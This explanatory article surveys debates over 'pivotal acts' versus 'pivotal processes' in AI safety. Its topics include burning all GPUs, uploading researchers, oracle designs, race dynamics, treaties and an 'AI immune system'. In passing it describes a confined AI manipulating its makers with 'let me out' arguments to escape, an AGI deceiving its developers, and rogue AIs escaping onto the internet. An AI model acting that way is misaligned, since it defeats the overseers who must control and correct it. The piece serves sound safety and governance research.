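# Pivotal Processes and Weak Pivotal Acts: Alternatives to One Developer Stopping All Others

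## What a pivotal act is and why a safe system is said to need one

In AI safety, a pivotal act is a single action by one actor that decisively improves humanity's chance of surviving advanced AI. Discussions of pivotal acts usually assume that one developer has built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can, and that other developers are close to doing the same. The idea comes from people in and around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that works on alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers intend. They came to think that it would not be enough for one developer to solve alignment, because others could still build an unsafe AGI.

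### Why one safe system may not be enough

In June 2022, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that if the leading AI developers all held back, they would only postpone the danger of someone destroying the world with AI. The chips that AI runs on are everywhere, he argued, and researchers keep publishing better algorithms, so weaker and weaker groups will become able to do it. He predicted that two years after the leading developer gains that ability, five others will have it too.

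A common reply is to use AI only for some task that seems harmless. Yudkowsky calls this "safe-but-useless". He argues that either the task requires powerful thinking, which makes the system dangerous, or it really is harmless and leaves every rival free to carry on. His example of a harmless object is a sponge, which is passively safe because it lacks the power to do great harm, so nobody has to keep a safeguard working. But owning a sponge does not prevent Facebook AI Research, his stand-in for a careless competitor, from destroying the world six months later. He thinks an AGI strong enough to prevent that would resemble a nuclear reactor core, which stays safe only as long as its operators maintain the properties that keep it from melting down.

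The argument assumes that several developers will reach dangerous capability within a short time, that at least one of them will get safety wrong, and that nothing else will stop that one. Yudkowsky gives intervals from six months to two or three years as illustrations and does not derive them from data. A longer lead would give governments and other developers more time to respond, as would a method of building safe AI that was cheap enough for everybody to adopt. Neither would remove the basic problem, though, because any lead eventually runs out and one unsafe system could cause global harm.

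Developers themselves now describe a milder version of it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a collective action problem in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its framework for managing catastrophic risk. In earlier versions, the company committed to bring the risk from its own models down to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It now separates the steps it will take regardless of others from a more ambitious set that it recommends to the whole industry but will not promise to follow alone. Its reason is that if one careful developer paused while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections "would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic is worried about what happens when a developer stops, and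 Yudkowsky about what happens when one succeeds, but in both cases everyone's safety depends on the least careful participant.

### The definition and what it excludes

Yudkowsky concluded that whoever first has a safe AGI must use it for something large enough to change this situation. *Pivotal act*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of alignment theory, defines such acts as actions "that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". The long time span excludes most good deeds, whose effects fade, but includes events that decide whether humanity survives. In practice, a pivotal act secures humanity's survival or drastically raises the odds of it. Until late 2021, researchers also applied the word "pivotal" to catastrophes, such as an AI taking over the world. They narrowed it because they had no precise way to refer only to acts that bring about a good outcome.

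Arbital explains the idea with a deck of cards. The aces are superintelligences, AIs far beyond human ability. A red ace is a good superintelligence and a black ace is a disastrous one. All other cards are lesser AI systems, such as voice assistants or chess programs. The dealer keeps turning cards until an ace appears or some other card stops the game. In a well-shuffled deck with R red aces and B black ones, the first ace to appear is red with probability R/(R + B), so adding voice assistants makes the game longer but doesn't change the odds. A card that changes the share of red aces from 10% to 90% is pivotal. Arbital calls a card that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% "highly desirable, but not pivotal", and a card that makes the dealer 1% slower isn't pivotal either.

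The entry calls the term "guarded", meaning that its users should resist stretching it, because of how people choose research. Suppose a funder who fears human extinction offers grants for AI safety. An applicant may prefer a problem that is sure to yield a paper, such as the effect of self-driving trucks on employment. The applicant can always construct a link to extinction, for example, by arguing that unemployment slows growth, slow growth makes countries more hostile, and hostility makes an arms race harder to prevent. Even if every step is true, the research is only one of a great many inputs to "a large pool of goodness" and is unlikely to change the final odds by much. Arbital describes this as bait and switch, because the applicant draws attention with extinction and then works on something of doubtful relevance to it. The entry concedes that the rule would be unnecessary if people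 could put solid numbers on what each project contributes.

The rule excludes some impressive achievements, such as curing cancer, making a billion dollars on the stock market, or proving the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Arbital's list also has a borderline category. One entry there, a unified world government with a powerful system for monitoring dangerous technologies, matters for any alternative to a single decisive act.

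Raemon (2022), in *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, complained that many people had stretched the term to cover anything that delays AGI by a few years or decades. A commenter on that post replied that a delay can count if somebody has a plan for using it. If a second project would secure humanity's survival given six years, an act that delays AGI by six years is enough, but without that project it only postpones the danger.

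Another commenter would drop the term because it draws an artificial line through a continuous range of actions and encourages people to look for heroic ones. Engineers make a nuclear plant safe mostly by adding layers of defence across much of the chain of possible failures, though a single dramatic intervention may occasionally save a plant. A defender of the term replied that AGI has no real precedent, and that no smooth process leads from the present to a good future without some major deliberate action. The card picture illustrates the disagreement. One card that moves the odds from 50% to 51% is not pivotal, but forty such cards would move them to 90%. The definition classifies single acts, so it cannot settle whether small ones add up. Raemon, who was unsure about the whole framework, thought that many vague plans sound helpful but would not get humanity out of danger even if combined,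 a claim that one has to check plan by plan.

### Burning the chips and uploading researchers

The best-known example of a pivotal act is Yudkowsky's "burn all GPUs". GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the chips developers use to train and run large AI models. In his example, an AGI designs microscopic machines that spread over the Earth and destroy every GPU, so no rival can build dangerous AI until someone restores the supply.

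Yudkowsky does not advocate this. He thinks the task is needlessly difficult to align because the machines would have to work in the open, in a hugely complicated environment. He believes people will not discuss any real candidate in public, so he picked an example he could disown. He does claim that it is a "mild overestimate" of the power a pivotal act requires, and he uses it to test proposals for making AI safe. He asks how a proposal would apply to a system able to shut down every GPU in the world, and finds that the proposed system is usually either too weak for the job or no longer easy to align. This argument depends heavily on the overestimate being mild, since if some act needed far less power, a proposal's failure on this test would be weak evidence against it. Yudkowsky maintains that a passively safe AI could not perform any pivotal act.

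Arbital gives a gentler example, in which an AI can design and build molecular machinery but its developers have kept it from modelling human minds in any detail. They instruct it to build a device that scans human brains and runs them as software, with as little error as possible. They then use the device to upload fifty researchers, who work on alignment at 10,000 times normal human speed and together do half a million researcher-years of work per calendar year.

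Uploading the fifty researchers does not save the world by itself, as they might fail. It counts as pivotal because they no longer have to race the rest of the world at equal speed and have almost unlimited time to check their work. The AI also does more than add to an existing supply of uploads, since without it there would be none. Rival developers still keep their chips and carry on, so once the researchers have a solution, somebody has to get the rivals to adopt it or build something that can hold them off. The researchers' speed gives them a head start on that task too.

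### An AI that only answers questions

Both examples involve an AI that acts on the physical world. Such a system is an agent, which means it chooses actions to bring about goals. For decades researchers have also considered question-answering systems, or oracles, which return answers or probabilities and take no actions of their own. The most developed current design is the Scientist AI, which Bengio, Cohen and colleagues proposed in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) as an alternative to the agents that leading companies are building.

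It has two parts. A world model generates theories that would explain the observed data and gives each a weight. An inference machine then takes a question X and a possible answer Y, and returns the probability of Y by averaging over the theories:

P(Y | X, data) = Σ P(Y | X, theory) × P(theory | data)

The weight of a theory, P(theory | data), increases with how well the theory predicts the data and decreases with its length. Each extra bit needed to write the theory down halves its prior probability, so ten extra bits cut it by a factor of 1,024. Suppose two theories of equal weight remain, and one gives a new compound a 30% chance of being toxic while the other gives it 2%. The system averages the two and outputs 16%. An ordinary neural network might fit only one of the theories and output its estimate with false confidence. The designers also separate facts from assertions. When the training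 data contain a sentence, the system takes as fact that somebody wrote it and assigns a separate probability to the sentence being true.

Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI needs three things to be dangerous in the way they fear: intelligence, room to act, and goals. Their design keeps the intelligence, reduces the room to act to the output of probabilities, and is meant to have no goals. It also keeps no memory from one question to the next. They have three uses in mind:

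- Human scientists would use it as a tool to speed up research, including research on AI safety.
- It would serve as a guardrail, estimating the harm of another AI's proposed action and blocking the action if the estimate is above a set limit.
- Researchers would use it to find out whether anyone can build a safe superintelligent agent, and if so how.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) is the newest account of the design. It calls the predictor "disinterested" because training never rewards it for what happens in the world after it gives an answer. From this and further assumptions, the paper proves an upper bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. The bound is the product of two quantities: the largest share of dangerous predictors among candidates that fit the training objective equally well, and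 the factor by which training could accidentally increase that share. The paper gives reasons to expect both to be small but does not prove that they are. The guarantee covers the predictor's own misalignment, but not misuse by people or the safety of agents built on top of it. The component that turns raw text into labelled facts and assertions has a list of requirements but no finished algorithm yet.

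A Scientist AI at full strength would not be passively safe. A user could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to reach some goal, carrying out the answers and feeding back the results. Its safety would depend on its design working and on controls over who uses it. Yudkowsky's question also applies, because a developer with a perfectly honest question-answering system has not yet stopped any other developer. Bengio and colleagues write that technical solutions also need legislation and international treaties, and that humanity may even need a safe superintelligent agent to defend itself against a rogue one. They also hope that countries will find it easier to agree on rules against the most dangerous kinds of AI if they can get many of AI's benefits safely.

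### Actors, force and capability

People arguing about pivotal acts tend to conflate how many actors take part, how much force they use, and how capable the AI must be.

The definition of a pivotal act specifies a single actor. The pivotal outcome, the changed state of the world that the act is meant to produce, need not come from one actor, and Andrew Critch's *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022) proposes reaching it through many acts by many people and institutions.

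An intervention is forcible to the extent that it overrides what other people would choose, even if it is nonviolent. Critch's *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022) criticises a plan in which a single team shuts down all other AGI projects "forcibly (even if nonviolently)". A cyberattack that wiped a rival's computers without hurting anyone would fit that description.

Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes an AI whose makers limit its power to what its assigned task requires. The less capability the task requires, the weaker and presumably safer the AI can be, so much depends on finding a task that requires little. Arbital's *Relevant limited AI* lists as an open problem how to find an AI constrained enough to be much safer and still useful enough to prevent catastrophe. For example, a program that can only prove theorems in a sealed box may meet the safety requirement, but nobody has found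 a way to save the world with it.

Burning all GPUs is extreme in all three respects. One developer does it, against the will of every chip owner on Earth, with an AI that can design and direct machines no human engineer could build. This may be why people who discuss the example so easily conflate the three. Uploading researchers also takes only one developer, but it uses almost no force, since the fifty can volunteer and nobody else loses any property. It still requires the AI to do engineering far beyond present human ability, though the work could perhaps stay inside one laboratory, which would make the AI easier to supervise than one directing a swarm of machines in the open air.

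Other combinations are possible. A government could bomb advanced chip factories with weapons it already owns, which is extremely forceful and requires no AI, though the chips already in use would survive. A treaty with inspectors and sanctions involves many actors, and its members can still severely punish a state or developer that refuses to join. Someone who rejects burning GPUs because it is an attack on other people is objecting to force, which is no reason to think that a weaker AI would be enough. The upload example is peaceful but needs an AI about as powerful as the one Yudkowsky considers so dangerous to build.

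## Objections to one developer shutting down its rivals

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, wrote *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* because he kept hearing the same case for a safe developer shutting down everyone else. Dozens of people had put it to him. Some were joking, but at least a dozen meant it. He breaks the argument into two premises and a conclusion:

1. AGI could cause human extinction unless its makers align it very carefully.
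2. If the first group to build a safe AGI allows other projects to continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI that causes extinction.
3. Therefore the first group should use its AGI to find and destroy the other projects' hardware.

Critch accepts the first premise, and accepts the second if "the group allows" is changed to "the world allows". The original wording makes the first group responsible for everyone else's projects, so it seems natural that this group should act. With Critch's wording, somebody has to stop the unsafe projects, but who should do it is an open question.

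He argues that the conclusion doesn't follow, because a developer with an AGI need not use it directly against its rivals. Well before then, the developer will probably have built systems whose abilities surprise people. It can demonstrate these systems to influential outsiders who have no stake in the race and had doubted that such abilities were possible or worrying. Those outsiders can then help bring in regulation, so the developer no longer has to do everything itself, by force, at the last minute.

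This answer depends on outsiders responding. One commenter on the post brought up gain-of-function research, in which biologists make pathogens more dangerous to study them. The world has not banned it, despite many ideas for regulating it and many frightening demonstrations. AI looks harder to regulate, since everyone understands plagues and no great profits depend on gain-of-function work. A year later the same commenter partly conceded the point because governments had moved marginally closer to stopping AI research, though a ban still looked unlikely.

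September 2026 provided a better test. NDTV's *Resignations, Slowdown Calls* reports that OpenAI admitted, just before announcing its Astra model, that it was increasingly unable to control or even monitor its systems. Within days, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had all called for slower development. President Donald Trump called the alarm a "hoax" and argued that a slowdown would only help China. Chinese state media accused Anthropic's chief executive of Cold War tactics. But two members of Congress introduced a bill to suspend AI development until the United States has a federal regulator, according to The Standard's *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026). Industry leaders and a few legislators thus responded to the evidence more readily than the president did. That fits the commenter's pessimism better than Critch's hopes, although the first two weeks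 of a political argument are weak evidence about the next several years.

### Harm from the plan before anyone carries it out

Critch separates the harm of the act from the harm of intending it. The act itself would be a large-scale invasion of other people's property, which is dangerous whoever does it. Using an AGI adds to the danger because the AGI might be deceiving its makers or be misaligned in some way they don't understand. This is true even if the AGI only recommends the attack and people carry it out. Another commenter noted that a confined AI would use arguments like "let me out so I can stop the bad AI companies" to get free. A developer that has spent years planning to stop its rivals would presumably be easier to convince.

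The harm from the intention starts much earlier. A project that plans to disable its rivals has to hire people who will tolerate a hostile attitude to the rest of the world, and other institutions become unwilling to work with it. Critch also expects the feeling of "us against the world" inside the organisation to weaken as the staff grows and people leave, and colleagues to start distrusting new recruits who express ordinary outside opinions. If the team acquires a powerful technology, it will feel pressure to use it quickly, before competitors can defend themselves or shut the project down.

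Rivals will also find out that the developer is willing to break into their facilities, if only because staff change jobs. They may fear for their own safety as well as their hardware, since people could be hurt in a raid on a data centre. Critch predicts that they will become more desperate and take more risks to win.

Another forum commenter modeled the point about racing as a simple game. Two equally capable developers each choose whether to accelerate or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 0. Accelerating carries a probability *p* of catastrophe, in which case each gets −1. A developer that builds the first friendly AI gets *a*, and its rival gets a smaller amount *b*.

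Suppose first that the winner immediately takes control of all other AI development. Then the world runs the risk only once, even if both developers race. A developer that races against a racing rival expects

−p + (1 − p)(a + b)/2

and one that drops out expects

−p + (1 − p)b.

Racing is better whenever *a* is greater than *b*, no matter how small the difference. If the winner cannot stop the loser, the world runs the risk twice, and each racer expects

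−(1 − (1 − p)²) + (1 − p)²(a + b)/2.

For example, suppose *p* and *a* are both 0.1 and *b* is 0.05. If the winner takes control, racing is worth −0.0325 and dropping out −0.055, so neither developer wants to drop out, though both would be better off if both held back. If the winner can't take control, racing is worth about −0.129 and dropping out is still worth −0.055. Each developer then prefers to drop out, and once one does, the other does better by holding back too.

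So the prospect of a pivotal act can keep a race going that would otherwise stop. But if both developers would race anyway, then with the same numbers, an act that ends the race after the first attempt cuts the chance of catastrophe from 19% to 10%. The case for the act therefore depends heavily on whether developers would race without it.

One reply to Critch was that AI companies would race anyway, because they already have more than enough reasons to. Recent events support this. Critch noted in 2022 that the leading companies did not seem to espouse pivotal acts, yet they have raced. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after working at OpenAI, accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence. According to his account in The Standard, people at Anthropic understand the stakes but believe that nobody else will act responsibly, so they have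 to get there first. That reason for racing does not involve a plan to disable anyone's hardware.

Another reply was that Critch lists the drawbacks of aiming for a unilateral act without comparing that plan to the alternative. The commenter who had raised gain-of-function research thought one developer was orders of magnitude more likely to succeed than an agreement among all the major governments, even allowing for how rivals would react. Critch answered that people who make this comparison tend to leave out the years of fear and mistrust that would precede the act. Neither gave much evidence for his estimate.

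Somebody else suggested as a compromise that nobody should found a company in order to commit a pivotal act, but that a well-meaning developer that happens to be able to perform one should do so. They argued that people who want power will use such an AI whatever the norms are, so a norm against using it restrains only the scrupulous. That is a fair point about whether to act once able, but it does less to address rivals' fear beforehand, because a rival who knows that every well-meaning developer will act when it can has much the same reason to worry.

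### Who should be able to shut down AI hardware

Critch's "Idea A" is that humanity should develop the ability to destroy AI hardware, for instance with electromagnetic pulse devices that disable electronics without a nuclear explosion. People would use them in an emergency, such as when an AGI had escaped onto the internet or a country was building one recklessly. He prefers them to explosives because they do less collateral damage. "Idea B" is that AGI developers should plan and build this ability, which he rejects for the reasons already given. An AI company that prepares to attack hardware is threatening its direct competitors, whereas a public authority with the same equipment is at least not competing with them.

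Yudkowsky called Idea A "obviously impossible in real life" and challenged Critch to get gain-of-function research banned first, which he considered much easier. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he argues more broadly that every known pivotal act lies outside the Overton window, the range of policies that people treat as politically acceptable, and will stay there. If he is right, handing the job to governments makes it more legitimate but also means it won't happen. He also thinks that milder proposals often sound mild because they are vague. In a comment on Critch's *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he asked what violence its supporters had in mind for countries that refused to let anyone monitor their computers. Idea A leaves that question open, because it changes who authorises the force but still requires somebody to use it on a country that won't comply.

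A developer could combine the two ideas by first asking governments to act and falling back on its own AGI if they refuse. A commenter found this reasonable but noted that the developer would have to decide when to give up on governments, and that if it is impatient or frightened enough, the plan becomes Idea B.

MIRI now campaigns for government action. MIRI (2026) still holds that catastrophe is the most likely result if anyone builds a superhuman AI with present methods. Its governance team's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that countries halt development until they can proceed safely, and treats a halt as the only acceptable answer to the risk of an AI takeover. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, an essay that argues for such a treaty, proposes putting all the expensive chips used to grow and run large AIs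 in a limited number of data centres under international supervision. It acknowledges that this is a use of force, but one that is "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided", because everyone knows the rule in advance and can comply, whereas a hidden swarm of GPU-destroying machines would give nobody that opportunity.

This is close to Critch's position on who should act, but it does not withdraw Yudkowsky's claim about what a lone developer would need to do without a treaty. Some developers are also asking for limits. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported that OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, want AI companies to agree on how far to go, with safeguards in place before each step up. Such an agreement involves no attack on anyone, so it does nothing about a company that won't join.

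### The same power could rule the world

Alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that many proposed pivotal acts give one AI company a decisive strategic advantage, meaning military or technological power so great that nobody can resist it. The company then uses this power for something fairly modest, such as restricting powerful computers, but the same power would let it "arbitrarily dictate a new world order". Christiano thinks existing states would correctly see this as a threat to their existence.

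Yudkowsky has more or less conceded the technical part of this objection. When someone asked him how a team that had melted the world's GPUs would avoid arrest, he answered that machines able to find and melt every GPU farm could probably melt other things too, or credibly threaten to. That ability would help the team defend itself, but it would also let the team disarm any army on Earth, and no government could be sure that the team would stop at GPUs.

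Defenders of pivotal acts reply that they want the least capable AI that can do the job, perhaps one that is very good at designing tiny machines and deliberately poor at everything else. That could make the AI safer, but its makers would still be extremely powerful if they had a narrow tool that could destroy any electronic device in the world.

Christiano also thinks that preferring this route to ordinary political influence requires extreme confidence about how governments will behave. He agrees with Yudkowsky that stopping the development of powerful AI is a very hard problem of international coordination, and says the response to COVID-19 lowered his expectations of governments. Even so, he gives policy success a higher probability than Yudkowsky gives human survival. He also thinks Yudkowsky underestimates how hard it would be for a developer to take over covertly, how forcefully governments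 would respond, and how "toxic" such a plan is. Christiano mostly states these disagreements without arguing for them, so they show where an experienced researcher disagrees with Yudkowsky but do little to refute him.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in March 2025 that a country openly seeking a monopoly on superintelligence would provoke its rivals into sabotage, including attacks on data centres. Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026) cites their work against the idea that America should simply win the race. If the argument is right about countries, a company with no army is in an even weaker position, and its rivals would have strong reason to attack before its AI was ready.

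Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, considers how a company could gain such power. The top developers are now within a few months of one another, which makes it hard for any of them to dominate. She thinks this could change if AI systems start to improve AI research very quickly. She also expects every country's military to depend on AI for protection against everyone else's AI, and calls that precarious even if the systems do what their owners want. Solving alignment therefore doesn't answer Christiano's objection, which is about what a developer's owners could do with an obedient AI.

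### The day after

Even if the developer destroyed every GPU, chip factories could make more. One critic of Critch's opponents pointed out that every government would now regard the developer as an enemy. Unless the developer defeated their armed forces or persuaded them to cooperate, they would rebuild and continue in a much more hostile world. A pivotal act was supposed to be attractive because it required less than a fully aligned superintelligence, but the critic concluded that the developer would have to become a world government, and that an AI able to bring this about safely might be nearly as hard to build.

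The reply was that melting the GPUs would then not count as a pivotal act, because a pivotal act would also have to stop people from making more GPUs. That is correct by definition, but it means the act itself must solve the difficult problem of preventing new production. Someone suggested machines that stay in the environment, destroy GPUs for as long as anyone builds them, and do nothing else. The critic expected engineers to design chips that the machines would not recognise as GPUs.

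Wei Dai, a writer on AI strategy, expected the nearest authorities to arrest the team, seize its AGI and use it for something else.

Yudkowsky replied that he did not see how anyone would get into a position to perform the act in the present world, even if alignment were solved. He thought that none of the governments hosting the big AI companies would knowingly go along with it, because nobody in charge would understand why it was necessary. He called this a further social problem and did not know how to solve it, though it looked much less impossible than alignment. The best he could imagine was something like an emergency pact between Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and the government of Singapore. Dai doubted that a small country could keep such an AI when larger countries wanted it.

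A partial attack would have most of these consequences without the benefit. One engineer compared the cyberattack version with Stuxnet, a computer worm that sabotaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. Its makers knew exactly which machines they were attacking and probably had the resources of two states, but by the engineer's estimate they destroyed only about a tenth of the centrifuges. An attack on all AI projects would have to reach many different systems, including ones with no internet connection, and would miss backups and spare chips in storage. AI has become very good at finding software vulnerabilities, as Cotra notes, so that part of the work is easier than it was in 2022, but spare chips in storage are no easier to hack.

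Another objection is that whoever controls the AI might not stop at one task. Some defenders want the developer to end the immediate danger and leave all lasting decisions about the future until humanity has time to think. This is sensible advice, but whoever controls the AI has to keep following it. A sceptic predicted that a government that took charge of such a system for one limited task would go on to give it others, and that somebody unwise would eventually be in control.

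### Whether to rule the idea out

Rob Bensinger, then at MIRI, welcomed discussion of pivotal processes, in which many actors share the work, but objected to treating pivotal acts as villainous. In his comments on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he imagined someone who believes that humanity probably won't need a pivotal act but sees a 10% chance that it will. If that person helps make the idea unmentionable, humanity will be unprepared in the cases where it does need one. Bensinger thought most of humanity's hope lay in such an act. Another participant put the chance that a deliberately planned pivotal act is the solution at 2–5%. Bensinger gave a similarly low figure for pivotal processes and proposed that each side publicly take the other's option seriously.

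He also argues that Critch's worry about rashness is a reason to discuss pivotal acts. If people are afraid to discuss them, a developer that suddenly believes it needs one will have to improvise, and he thinks a rushed plan is much more likely to end in disaster than one that people have criticised for decades.

This is a good argument for open research, but Critch's strongest points still hold because they are about what happens when an AI company adopts the plan. Outsiders can study whether a pivotal act is necessary without any company adopting the plan. Studying it is harder to separate from adopting it when the people in the discussion work for AI companies, since a competitor may not be able to tell a thought experiment from a strategy.

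### Which objections a gentler act avoids

Bensinger's preferred example is much less destructive than burning GPUs. An AGI would help upload the best thinkers, much as in Arbital's example, but thousands of fast-running copies would then watch AGI projects around the world and intervene locally before any project became dangerous. Most chip owners would lose nothing, governments would have no global shortage to repair, and researchers at other companies would have less reason to fear for their lives. If the developer were wrong about the danger, the mistake would also do far less harm.

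Christiano's objection still applies, because thousands of very fast minds could design weapons as easily as they could monitor laboratories. The objection about consent also applies, since nobody would have agreed to the monitoring or to the developer's judgement of which projects are dangerous. The incentive to race remains too, because the two-developer game depends on whether the winner gets to control everyone else, not on whether the winner uses violence. Avoiding physical damage would not satisfy Critch, whose examples of force include threats and AI-generated mass media campaigns to get competitors shut down by legal means.

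An act by one developer can avoid nearly all of these objections if the people it affects agree to it. Suppose a developer published a cheap and reliable way of making AGI safe, and every other developer chose to use it. That would be a pivotal act under the definition, but it would not be unilateral, and no developer would have to dominate the others. The weakness is that a single developer who refused the method could still cause the catastrophe, which is how people arrived at the idea of forcing such a developer to stop.

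A proposal on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate took place, suggests a middle course for a developer that can build an aligned AI alone but cannot organise an international project. The developer would promise not to make anyone regret having supported the project or failed to oppose it. It would obey international law, compensate economies that it disrupted, and use superhuman persuasion only to argue validly for true conclusions. The proposal allows two exceptions to obeying the law. The developer could offer prisoners who face execution or mistreatment a place in its space colonies, and it could break any law to prevent a catastrophe on the scale of a nuclear war, though only as far as necessary. For example, it could sabotage a laboratory that was about to release a lethal AI if neither the laboratory nor the authorities would act in time.

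These promises would give other people much less to fear, but they require a better AI. A machine that burns GPUs has one fixed task, whereas an AI bound by these promises has to find plans that meet a long list of conditions and judge when an exception applies. The developer would also have to keep the promises when nobody could force it to. One reader noticed that the first promise, as written, would still let the winner punish people who had not helped. The proposal's author agreed that the developer should explicitly rule this out.

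## Pivotal processes: many actors producing the same outcome

Someone who rejects a shutdown by one developer still has to explain how the world becomes safe. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch argues that humanity should still aim for a pivotal outcome, the safer state of the world that a pivotal act is meant to produce, but should stop expecting one person, institution or AI system to produce it alone. He uses the term "pivotal process" for many people and institutions each doing part of the work.

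### The AI immune system

Critch's example of a pivotal outcome is an "AI immune system". The whole internet, including satellites and household devices, becomes far more secure. The system also includes a network of non-nuclear electromagnetic pulse emitters, which Critch wanted humanity to have for emergencies. When infrastructure appears to be running a rogue AI, meaning one outside its operators' control, the emitters physically shut that infrastructure down. An AI that escaped from a laboratory could break into few machines and would soon lose any it took over.

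If one institution built all this and imposed it on everybody else, that would be a pivotal act. But several states and companies could divide the work. One might design the emitters and another manufacture them, while each government installed them on its own territory and software companies repaired their own products. Critch calls this a pivotal process, even if the finished network has the same equipment in the same places.

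The two networks would probably differ in who controls them. A company that built the whole system could switch off any computer on Earth, which is the kind of power that worried Christiano. If each government controlled only the emitters in its own territory, nobody could switch off another country's computers. But a government that was proud of its own reckless laboratory could refuse to switch off that laboratory's computers.

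Critch assumes for the sake of argument that the immune system would be enough to make humanity safe. He admits that the idea would need many more details and improvements, and uses it only to show that there can be two ways to reach the same result.

### Why a process might be safer and easier

Critch concedes that it is usually harder to get a result from many actors than from one, because they have to coordinate. He thinks pivotal outcomes are an exception, and that a process is both safer and easier than a unilateral act.

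Critch argues that a pivotal process is safer because it can happen piecemeal. Suppose the first country to install emitters finds that they have shut down a hospital by mistake. Other countries can then correct the design before they install their own, whereas a developer that changes the whole world at once gets no trial run. He also expects relations between AI laboratories and armed forces to be less dangerous than if one laboratory planned to do everything itself.

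Critch thinks it is easier because nobody has to keep calming outsiders who fear that one group is about to change the world drastically on its own, or fill a laboratory with people who think like "villains", a word he takes from the alignment researcher John Wentworth. He adds that such employees are a threat to their own employer, because a person willing to violate a rival's property for the greater good might leave with an AGI on a thumb drive and use it against the company.

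Critch's argument that a pivotal process is safer is stronger than his argument that it is easier, since small steps give people a chance to notice mistakes. He supports the second claim by listing obstacles that a process avoids, but he doesn't weigh them against the difficulty of getting many governments to agree. He also says he isn't predicting success.

### The force hidden in the example

Yudkowsky replied first, asking what "way more secure" meant and whether Critch was imagining that superhuman AIs had rewritten the world's software so that nobody could break in, even through physical flaws in the chips. He also asked who would run the emitters, how they would watch every computer, and whether the "global dictatorship" in charge would stay friendly to its citizens. He said he had chosen "burn all GPUs" as his own example to be frank about how frightening these things are. He argued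 that nobody could judge whether Critch's proposal was less frightening until it was less vague.

A computer engineer in the same discussion said that, as far as they knew, non-nuclear pulse weapons still rely on chemical explosives, so a network of emitters might in practice be a network of missiles. If the system were in the United States and the suspect computer were in China or Russia, it would have to fire a missile into another country, and a false alarm would mean an unprovoked attack. Detecting a rogue AI at all would be a further problem.

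The engineer was more optimistic about security. A satellite can run one fixed program from memory that nobody can rewrite, accept very few kinds of message, and carry several computers that compare their results. People can build such systems without superhuman AI. Ordinary computers are much harder to protect because their purpose is to run other people's programs. Some parts of the immune system would therefore need no advanced AI, while others might need a great deal of it. Dividing the work among more institutions wouldn't reduce the amount needed.

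Yudkowsky's criticism weakens the example more than the definition. A pivotal process can be violent, since fifty governments can bomb a fifty-first. But if the fifty have agreed to the rules, they use force only against the holdout, whereas burning all GPUs attacks everyone who owns one.

A later commenter pointed out a bigger gap, which is that nobody had described a pivotal process as concretely as the standard pivotal act. In that act, it is clear what the final state is (nobody else has the hardware to build an AGI) and how a powerful AI could bring it about. The commenter doubted that the immune system was achievable, or that it would be pivotal if achieved, and suspected that acts and processes can reach quite different sets of outcomes. If so, Critch can't take an outcome as given and ask which route to it is nicer, because the process may not lead there. MIRI's 2025 draft treaty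 is much more concrete, and its need for force is explicit, unlike the immune system's.

### Two meanings of "safer"

Bensinger pointed out that "safer" can mean "less likely to cause a bad outcome" or "less likely to be followed by" one. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the US Food and Drug Administration banned testing for the virus. The ban was safer in the first sense because it reduced the risk that a test would harm somebody, but the lack of testing led to much more harm. Developers who refuse to attempt pivotal acts may likewise become less dangerous themselves while leaving humanity more exposed to danger from everyone else.

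Most of Critch's reasons concern harm that planning a pivotal act would cause, such as fear among rivals. Bensinger wanted a separate argument that there would be fewer catastrophes if developers relied on a pivotal process instead.

Bensinger also worries about delay. He expects that once some group has worked out how to build AGI, an AGI will destroy the world within a few years unless somebody completes a pivotal act or process first. He expects careful developers to be much slower than careless ones. If a careful developer has to wait for extra approvals, it may finish too late, or it may skip safety work to make up the time. He favours slowing the whole field down today, but objects to slowing a careful project once it is building and deploying an AGI. He also fears that a plan with many layers and participants will obscure the part that is supposed to save the world, leaving critics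 unable to see its flaws.

The seriousness of the delay depends on which developers have to wait. If a committee supervises only the most careful developer, that developer loses ground to less careful ones, which wouldn't happen under a rule that binds every developer. The immune system wouldn't slow any developer, because states could build it while AI research continued, but it would have to work before anybody built an unsafe AGI.

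Another commenter thought this deadline was the main issue. They argued that once a developer has an aligned AGI, its earlier attitude to acting alone hardly matters, because it can ask the AGI whether to act alone or with others. On this view, a process is useful mainly if it finishes before then, and the commenter thought a Manhattan Project for alignment had a much better chance. Rivals have little reason to be reassured by this argument, since they can't check beforehand that the AGI will be aligned or that its owners will take its advice. Someone else replied that the process might succeed by ensuring that nobody builds an autonomous AGI until researchers have solved alignment.

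### Whether small shifts can add up

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, complained that the idea of a pivotal act makes people overlook gradual change. He gave the example of a process with an 80% chance of getting 20% of AI developers per year to take safety seriously. Several years of such a process might together be pivotal, even though no single year would be.

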